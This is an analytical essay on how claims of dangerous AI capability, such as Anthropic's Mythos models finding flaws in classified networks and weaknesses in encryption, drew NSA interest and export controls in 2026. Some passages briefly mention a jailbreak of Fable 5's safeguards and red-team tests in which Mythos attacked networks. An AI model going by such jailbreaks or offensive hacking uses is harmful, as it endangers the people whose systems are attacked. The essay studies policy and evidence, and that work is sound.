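Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, even though the order was about foreign nationals, because Anthropic could comply only by turning the model off for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported this, citing two anonymous sources, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) also listed the NSA among the affected users.

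The agency's red teams also lost access, according to a US official whose account Defense One relayed, because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had designed that program mainly for companies, and it did not protect the red teams' access when Anthropic had to shut down the model. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable a model the military relied on, but in June another government department caused the cutoff.

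Reddie (2026), citing a Semafor report, wrote that the June 26 exemption covered government agencies as well as large American companies. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos, according to the Times.

The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute. On June 22, while the order was still in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA's cybersecurity director signed alongside officials from the other four countries. They urged organizations to install fixes faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, and use AI in their own defenses. At the time, the order barred citizens of the other four countries from using two of the best models for that work.

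The agencies did not name a model. CyberScoop took the warning to mean that abilities like those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best systems would be widely available within the year, but the warning itself was less specific. The agencies' statement is evidence that intelligence agencies had accepted the general danger, but it was advice to business leaders and contains no sign that they wanted to buy a particular model.

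### Senator Warner's remark

On June 11, the day before the export order, Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and "not in weeks, but in hours". He attributed this to General Rudd, the head of the NSA, who had told him privately, so the public had only Warner's version. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

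The Economist quoted the remark accurately on June 14. About a week later the remark spread on social media, where people turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defense editor and the article's author, then wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted not adding caveats.

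Joshi later posted a correction from a US official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was part of an authorized red-team exercise to test the security of internal networks. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carried a narrower account that an official gave the Associated Press. That official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

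If that official is right, Warner was wrong to say "broke into", because finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. "Almost all" is doubtful too, since the official spoke only of certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems. Warner's account would then show only that the model found something quickly.

The test probably involved the earlier Mythos Preview, which the NSA had reportedly been using since April. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* attributed the break-ins to Mythos 5 and described the controls as a response to the growing risk, but Mythos 5 was only two days old at the time of the June 11 hearing, and Rudd must have spoken to Warner before then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* gave the date of the hearing as the date of the test, and suggested that the test explained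 the export order.

The test may still have influenced the export order. An official who had just learned of flaws in classified systems would have good reason to want Mythos locked down until the government fixed them, as the official quoted by Axios wanted. But the known explanation for the order is Amazon's jailbreak report, and the connection to the test is a guess.

To judge what Mythos did, an outsider would need to know whether it worked on real networks or copies, what access the testers had at the start, and how long the same team usually took without it. Suppose a red team already has ordinary user accounts on 20 classified systems and normally needs three weeks to find a serious flaw in each. With Mythos, it needs six hours. A general could fairly summarize this to a senator as "hours, not weeks." But a listener who didn't know about the accounts could easily conclude, wrongly,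 that Mythos had broken in from outside.

Britain's AI Security Institute had published the conditions of its tests of Mythos Preview, so readers could see the limits of the results. The NSA can't be as open about tests on a classified network, because the same details would help an enemy attack it. A senator can therefore make a striking claim public while the facts needed to check it stay secret.

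Unlike the public, an intelligence official with the right clearance may be able to see the test results, or at least ask the people who ran the exercise. The exaggerated version therefore probably did more to impress the public than to win over the agencies. It came from a senator who wanted stricter rules, not from Anthropic, although a remark attributed to the head of the NSA was better publicity for the model's power than anything the company could have written itself.

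### Wanted and restricted for the same ability

Anthropic's own claims made the jailbreak report more alarming. Amazon had shown Fable 5 doing work that weaker models could also do, and the government did not order those models off the market. Officials worried about Fable 5 because, behind its safeguards, it had the hacking ability that Anthropic had been warning about since April. Anthropic's finding that this ability was dangerous had helped it attract the NSA, and it also gave the Commerce Department a reason to intervene.

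This put Anthropic in an awkward position as a seller. It wrote in its June 30 post that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model", and that Fable 5, the public version, offered no unique offensive capability. Both claims can be true, but only as long as Fable 5's safeguards hold. Agencies had to believe the first claim to want Mythos, and regulators had to believe the second before they would let Fable 5 back on sale.

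More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives challenged the first claim in a letter asking the government to lift the order. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they were right, officials had overestimated both the model's value and the danger of releasing it. The signatories wanted access restored, so they had a reason to play down the danger. The spring tests of exploit-building also suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals at the time, though OpenAI and others then had two months to catch up.

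The restrictions hurt Anthropic's commercial business as well as its government business. Fable 5, its new model for ordinary customers, was unavailable for almost three weeks, soon after the company had filed confidentially to go public. The order also affected Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which at the administration's request first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

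The dispute also brought developers into closer contact with the agencies. In early August, officials told leading AI companies that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified American systems. The policy exempted Chinese models that anyone can download, and an executive briefed on it complained to the Times that these could be just as dangerous. Through the reviews, officials could learn about an American model's hacking ability before it went on sale, and some of those officials might work with agencies that wanted to use the model.

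## October to December 2026: Cryptographic weaknesses and the NSA's request to pause

In autumn 2026, the NSA asked leading American AI developers to pause part of their research. Since the summer, the companies had been privately telling the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. There is no report that the NSA bought anything because of these findings, even though codebreaking is one of its central jobs. If findings of dangerous capabilities attract buyers, these should have been among the most attractive yet.

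### Why a secret weakness is worth more

Much of the internet's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one common system, a computer multiplies two enormous prime numbers, and anyone who could recover the primes from the product could read the messages. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system, relies on a different calculation that is also hard to reverse. A much faster way to reverse either calculation would weaken every program that relies on it.

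Suppose a spy agency has such a method and has been recording a foreign embassy's encrypted cables for years. It can read those recordings, and any new cables until the embassy learns of the weakness and changes its encryption. After that, it can read only the older cables. A maintainer can sometimes fix an ordinary software flaw in days, but replacing a form of encryption takes far longer. The NSA warned in December that some devices might need new hardware because their built-in algorithms are hard to update.

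American embassies, banks and military suppliers use much of the same cryptography as the NSA's targets, so a rival with the method could read their messages too. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. The agency's spying and defensive work conflict here, because it can't warn the whole country without also warning its targets. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian, who said that with the NSA one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

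### From private reports to a public warning

Anthropic published some of its early findings on July 28. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed this kind of work because the world was choosing new encryption standards and AI could help test them before everyone depended on them.

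Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of December 6, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about their progress since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then requested a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Geo News' reprint of a December 6 Reuters story, gives the fullest account, based on two anonymous sources. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's stopped in November, and by November 30 The Information had reported that OpenAI had recently paused too. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

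The New York Times had already reported on December 3 that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Wheatley dates the order to the week of the NSA's public warning, which conflicts with a pause that began in October.

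The NSA issued that warning on December 2, telling the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. It gave the AI companies' discoveries as one reason. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the warning came with guidance to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

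The NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". The same day, it said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that the recent advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because an attack that becomes practical in five years threatens a secret that must be kept for 20 years.

The government was already making the switch. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed it up, and on September 30 the NSA announced measures, citing the threat from quantum computers. The AI findings therefore made an existing policy more urgent.

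### What the companies found and withheld

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on, during tests of models they had not released. These weaknesses lie "in the underlying mathematics", so they existed before anyone used AI to look for them. The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, the models, their methods or the exact dates. They said the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

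Outsiders can't check any of this, but there is evidence besides the companies' word. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, and a post by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal".

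Part of the public alarm arose because people confused these findings with papers that Anthropic had published on November 30. The papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explained in Fortune that the quantum attack they describe would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the affected standards, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Anthropic published the papers after its reported pause had begun, so it was still releasing some of its cryptography work.

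*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) lists several experts' guesses about what the secret findings affect. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Faisal reports that RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA, was not broken.

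As Schneier noted, "broken" has a special meaning here. Cryptographers may call a system broken when someone finds an attack that takes less work than the system was supposed to require, even if nobody could carry it out. The best publicly known ordinary attack on P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If a model found one that took 2<sup>100</sup>, it would be a major result, about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years. The same machine could finish an attack that took 2<sup>70</sup> steps in about 20 minutes. A spy agency would pay a great deal for the 2<sup>70</sup> attack, but might value the 2<sup>100</sup> one mainly as a clue to finding a better one.

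### What the NSA proposed

The NSA has shared three proposed rules with AI companies, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would be the first to see any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The NSA did not comment. In their joint statement, the companies already promised part of what the second proposal would require, namely stronger safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

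Reuters described a clearance requirement as potentially the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control strong encryption programs. The new requirement would limit the spread of ways to break encryption rather than encryption itself.

The first look would matter most to the NSA as a spy agency. Even a few months' head start could let it read recorded traffic, or protect American networks before a rival learned of the weakness. Soghoian thinks the government's process for disclosing software flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If it doesn't, the NSA could keep a finding to itself without going through that process.

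The December warning is evidence that the NSA was acting defensively this time. If it had mainly wanted to exploit the weakness, it would have had little reason to publicly urge the country's most important networks to move to new encryption, because foreign governments can read the advice too. The reported motive for the pause was also partly defensive, since intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work. But foreign ministries that are slow to act on the warning will remain exposed, and the NSA may know more than they do about how they are vulnerable.

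### The objections

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with national-security agencies but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories, so a pause by cautious American companies would not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

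Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, which Johnson reads as an objection to limits on American research. Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

How much harm a pause does depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. This assumes Chinese developers are working just as hard on code-breaking, which the estimates do not show.

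The clearance proposal also creates a staffing problem, because the companies' foreign researchers would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. The other source said some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and then be forbidden to read them.

Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long halt, but it doesn't fully address the fear of theft. Copying a finished attack is much faster than discovering it, so a short pause to improve security could be worthwhile even if rivals would eventually succeed by themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more sympathetic to the government than the joint statement might suggest. He told a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

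### The reported review of unreleased models

VandeHei also claimed more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". In the article, he does not name the models or anyone who confirmed this, or explain what "rejected" means in practice.

Some of these may be cases that were already public, such as the June export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. If there are others, the NSA has secretly influenced which products American companies can sell. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. The second claim is too strong, because CAISI has tested leading models for years, though with borrowed NSA specialists.

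A company that needs the NSA's approval for a release has a reason to keep the agency happy, perhaps by offering it early or generous access. Such an offer would make it harder to tell a sale from a concession, but no report describes a company trading access for approval.

### Standing with the government or freedom to sell

The findings arguably raised the companies' strategic standing. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. By December, Anthropic was consulting closely with the government on what to disclose and when, and the White House was promoting its joint statement with OpenAI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation with the companies "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". VandeHei thinks the NSA's role in AI safety almost certainly helped Clayton get the job of leading Trump's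 AI task force.

However, officials were praising cooperation, and from cloud providers and chipmakers as well as AI developers. They had other reasons to take the models seriously. In their December 2 statement, the NSA and its partners noted that frontier models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and drew the connection to encryption themselves. An agency that employs so many mathematicians would have noticed those results without a private briefing.

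The disadvantages for the companies are easier to identify. In July, Anthropic could publish its attacks, explain how it found them and take the credit. By December, it could not name the algorithms its new findings affected, its cryptography research had reportedly been on hold for about two months, and it was adding restrictions to models it sells. Few customers buy a model to attack encryption, so the lost revenue is probably small. But researchers who test cryptographic systems may find the models less useful, and scientists who can't publish their best work may look for another employer.

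The NSA also got much of what a buyer might want, with no reported payment. It learned of the weaknesses, had a say in when the public would hear about them, and was seeking to see future findings first. A rule guaranteeing the NSA that access would weaken a developer's position in any sale of findings. The NSA would still need a capable model and a great deal of computing power to produce its own. A contract for those would be evidence that the findings had helped to win business, though it could well be classified, and the NSA was already using Anthropic's models before the pause.

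The record fits a loss of freedom for the companies better than a sales success, although both could be true. The NSA could value the companies highly and want more control over them for that reason.

The companies told the government first and kept the findings secret for months, and the NSA's public warning came sooner than they had expected. When they did speak publicly, they stressed that there was no immediate threat. This is slight evidence that they weren't seeking publicity. But the private reports alone can't show whether sales were part of the purpose, because a responsible researcher and a company hoping to interest the NSA would both report a serious weakness this way.

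## How selling danger to agencies differs from criti-hype

The NSA heard about the cryptographic weaknesses months before the public did, and it employs mathematicians who can judge such claims. Most people who hear an AI company call its own product dangerous have neither early notice nor that expertise. Critics who call these warnings disguised advertising are usually thinking of the public, and much of their argument doesn't apply to agencies.

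### The case against public warnings

Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, a Bloomberg column published two days after Anthropic announced Mythos. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of an existential risk. More recently, Olson writes, Altman and other executives have been warning about jobs.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. A carmaker that believed this would stop selling the trucks. The comparison implies that an AI company that keeps selling either doubts its warning or gains from it.

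Other critics think AI companies gain politically from talk of danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that these companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas American cigarette executives in 1953 responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which opens with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, similarly argues that talk of danger helps hold off regulators.

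The charge that warnings about dangerous models are marketing is hardest to answer when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that Mythos was probably not as bad as reported, but admitted he had not used it. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and the role of human helpers were unclear. Another friend told him it was "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering" used as marketing. Marcus still credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and concluded that governments should oversee what companies release.

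On this version of the argument, a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true, and the public can't check, so the company's sincerity is of little help to the reader. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the problem from the developers' side. Developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that nobody outside can observe. Outsiders couldn't tell a sincere warning of this kind from marketing.

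Newport's comparison fails in one respect, because a truck that catches fire is useless to everyone, while a model that breaks into computers is useful to whoever controls it. A closer comparison would be a locksmith who announces a tool that opens nearly every lock in town. The police would have good reason to ask for that tool, even though householders would be right to worry about it.

### The two audiences compared

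When a product is described as dangerous, the public sees a threat to itself, but an agency may see a way to hurt someone else, such as a foreign government whose networks it wants to enter. The NSA seems to have considered both possibilities with Mythos, since it reportedly tried the model on its own systems first and later looked for weaknesses in foreign ones. When an agency can't lawfully use the harmful ability, as with biological weapons, its position is closer to the public's because it mainly wants protection.

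Agencies can also test a model themselves, though this is an advantage only for those that have access and use it. In April, most readers had to rely on Anthropic's examples and a list of hashes, while Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network.

Vague claims work better on the public than on agencies. A company can alarm voters or excite investors by saying that AI might end civilization, because voters and investors don't have to do anything with the claim. A military hacker has to know which systems a model can attack, what initial access it needs and how often it fails. But a vague claim may be enough to get an agency interested. The departments that asked the White House about Mythos within a week of its launch probably knew little beyond what Anthropic had published or told officials.

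Criti-hype, in which critics turn inflated claims about a technology into warnings, needs publicity. A finding of dangerous capability can interest an agency without publicity, as the cryptographic results did for months before newspapers reported them. Publicity may make a finding less valuable to a spy agency, because the agency's targets can learn of it too.

The public and agencies also offer a company different things. Public alarm brings attention, which might later lead to investment or gentler regulation. An interested agency can offer a contract or a way around a ban. Unlike the public, it can also make demands in return. It may expect access before others and priority when computing power is short, which was reportedly one reason the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in April.

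### A laser the size of a desk

The X-ray laser of the 1980s suggests that a seller can oversell a danger to an agency even when the agency has experts who can test the claim.

Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wanted to put a bomb in space with thin rods around it. When the bomb exploded, its energy would make each rod fire a beam of X-rays at a different Soviet missile. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes a leaked version with about 50 rods on one bomb.

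Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the laser to the Reagan administration. In December 1983, six days after an apparently successful underground test, he told the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an investigation by Congress's auditors, Teller wrote that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles, if they flew into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was then mostly theory, and nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

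Roy Woodruff, the laboratory manager responsible for the program, drafted letters correcting both claims. He wanted to tell Nitze that such a weapon was "not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send the letters, so he didn't. Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misinterpret him.

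He was partly right. In June 1985, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff that Teller was likely to "largely dwell on tentative developments" when he met President Ronald Reagan that afternoon, according to a memo quoted by the History News Network. Keyworth had evidently made allowances for his old mentor's enthusiasm, but Reagan was not a physicist. Even when an agency or a White House has many experts, the person making the decision may not be one of them.

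Officials with security clearances could hear the other side, but not all of them did. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours, six weeks after Teller's letter. He did not get to present his views to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter. He also did not reach William Casey, the CIA director, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed in April 1985. Parts of Wood's briefing relied on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. Even a sincere seller can mislead an expert by passing on a mistake that neither has noticed.

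### How secrecy delayed the correction

The public waited much longer for this information. Woodruff resigned as head of the laboratory's defense work in October 1985, and his complaint reached the press two years later. When reporters asked him which information was wrong, he answered, "You will never know", because it was legitimately classified (Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987)). The auditors published their account in June 1988, three and a half years after the letter about the desk-sized weapon, but they had to replace many dates and figures with general descriptions in brackets.

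Secrecy also helped the optimists. In a letter to The Wall Street Journal, Wood gave power figures for another Livermore device, the free-electron laser. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests*, several informed observers thought the figures greatly exaggerated the program's progress, but classification rules kept them from giving the correct ones. Andrew Sessler, a physicist who worked on the laser, complained to Batzel that the team could not publish its own results, while Wood, who was not on the team, had discussed them in a newspaper.

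GAO found that Woodruff and other managers had made statements similar to most of the ones he objected to. In January 1984, for example, Woodruff wrote that two of three measurements were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", though he had objected when Teller said nearly the same about all three. Livermore's scientists disagreed about which statements were accurate, and GAO did not try to settle the question. Officials who had heard the claims told an Energy Department investigator that they did not feel misled, though people who have been fooled may not want to admit it. In 1989 GAO refused a congressman's demand to retract the report (The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989)).

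A test in December 1985 showed that the laser's beam was dimmer than the scientists had believed, and attempts to focus it failed. Hecht suggests several reasons for the optimism, including a poor grasp of the engineering, a desire for glory and an attempt to fool the Soviets. He suspects all of them played a part and doubts anyone will ever know how much each mattered.

The error lasted partly because every test required a nuclear explosion. After a successful test in November 1980, the laboratory did not try again until March 1983, when the sensors failed. Before one later test, scientists at Livermore and another weapons laboratory said that a faulty measuring device had produced false readings. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon to delay the test, but it refused (Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*). Congress's auditors found no design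 flaw in the instruments but confirmed that Livermore's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some data (GAO (1986)).

Claims about biological weapons are slow to check too, but an agency can easily repeat a hacking test on its own machines. Secrecy can still make a claim hard to check, as it did with Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems. An agency's specialists therefore protect it best when they can repeat the test and the decision-maker listens to them.

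### Buyers who benefit from a large threat

An agency may not want to correct an exaggeration, because it has to persuade someone else to fund its work. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran Reagan's missile-defense program, depended on Congress for its budget. In September 1985 it publicized a test in which a laser destroyed an old Titan missile. The missile was anchored to the ground and pressurized so that it would explode, and the Los Angeles Times pointed out that a high-powered rifle would have done the same. Two months later, the administration quietly said it no longer considered that kind of laser promising.

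The organization bought technology from laboratories and companies and promoted the program to Congress. An official in that position can know a claim's weaknesses and still find it useful. *Edward Teller in the public arena*, published in Physics Today, says that on government policy Teller was "as often an instrument as an influence".

The X-ray laser could also justify spending as a threat, since encouraging reports about the American laser were a reason to worry about a Soviet one. The auditors noted that if the Soviets built one, American satellites might not survive, and the United States would have to design its defenses accordingly.

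Officials may also prefer to keep doubts private. After the auditors reported, Energy Secretary John Herrington said, "I put my money on Dr. Teller," and warned weapons scientists not to air disagreements that could damage the laboratory (Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

Agencies that deal with AI have similar incentives. A frightening model strengthens the argument for a larger cyber budget, and dangerous code-breaking results strengthen the NSA's argument that it should see such results first. This doesn't mean officials have inflated the danger. In December the NSA and its partners told the public that the cryptographic advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, which they would be unlikely to say if they wanted to cause alarm. But an agency's enthusiasm is weaker evidence for a developer's claim when the agency also benefits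 from that claim.

### Does alarm lower the military's standards?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worries more that agencies will rely on systems that don't work than that they will overpay. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that developers and AI safety groups use claims about an arms race with China and about existential risk to speed up military adoption, and that this lowers safety standards.

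Khlaaf and Myers West's argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Engineers can then check whether a system stays within that limit in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now both estimate the risk and set the limits, often without numbers. Developers also test a model's general abilities instead of its fitness for a specific task, whereas an aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements.

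They also think the shared vocabulary is misleading. A defense official who reads that a model has been through "red-teaming" or has a "safety case" may assume it has met a military standard, when the developer means something much looser. Company secrecy and military classification make the mistake hard for outsiders to catch.

Hacking results show how much the two kinds of testing differ. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale for safety equipment, and even its lowest level allows a system to fail no more than 10% of the times it is needed. In the British institute's first test, Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. That is alarming in an attacker, who can keep trying, but a safety system that failed 7 times in 10 would fall far short of the lowest level. The scale was not designed for hacking tools, so the comparison is only an illustration. Still,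 it would be a serious mistake for an official to conclude from the test that the military could depend on the model.

The argument is less convincing about why the military adopts AI. Some of the arms-race claims that Khlaaf and Myers West cite come from opinion articles, which are very different from a test result for a particular model. They also wrote a year before Mythos, when it was easier to dismiss dangerous abilities as speculative. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company argued that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the military wanted the restriction removed.

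### The case for telling the government anyway

Withholding a true but alarming finding would usually be worse than disclosing it, even if disclosure can push agencies into hasty purchases. Government testing depends largely on developers' cooperation, and a government that first learned of a dangerous ability from an attack would have lost the time it needed to prepare.

The cryptographic weaknesses are the clearest example. If Anthropic and OpenAI had said nothing because the news might make them look powerful, operators of sensitive networks would have started replacing their encryption later, and another country could have found the same weaknesses in the meantime. The boost to the companies' reputations is a small drawback compared with that risk.

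This reply justifies telling the government about a finding, but it doesn't justify a purchase. An official can believe that a model is dangerous, fix the flaws the model has found, and still refuse to use it in a military system until it passes the ordinary tests. Khlaaf and Myers West don't ask developers to hide true results, so the reply leaves much of their argument unanswered.

A developer that warns of rivals only months behind gives officials a reason to act before they have finished testing. They may sometimes be right to do so. A bank regulator, for example, can use an unreliable model to look for flaws because people check the results before acting on them, but a commander who lets the same model choose targets may not get a chance to correct its mistakes.

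### Why one announcement serves both audiences

A developer can't easily warn people about a dangerous capability without also attracting investors and intelligence agencies. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a bank's security chief could see the model's ability as a reason to install fixes, an investor as evidence that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, and an intelligence officer as a useful tool. Anthropic could have left out its passage about America's adversaries, which was plainly meant for Washington, but the rest would still have interested the NSA.

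A sale doesn't show that the developer exaggerated, because an accurate finding can also attract a buyer. Suppose agencies buy after 60% of accurate findings and 40% of exaggerated ones, because testing exposes some of the exaggerations. Someone who thought a finding was equally likely to be accurate or exaggerated should then lower the chance of exaggeration from 50% to 40% on learning of a sale. With other figures, the chance would still fall as long as agencies buy more often when a finding is accurate. If nobody tests the findings and the most dramatic claims sell best, a sale would be a reason to suspect exaggeration. A second contract, signed after a year of use, would be better evidence that the model does what its maker claimed.

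A sale is even weaker evidence of the seller's good faith. Edward Teller may well have believed in his X-ray laser, but his sincerity had no effect on how well it worked.
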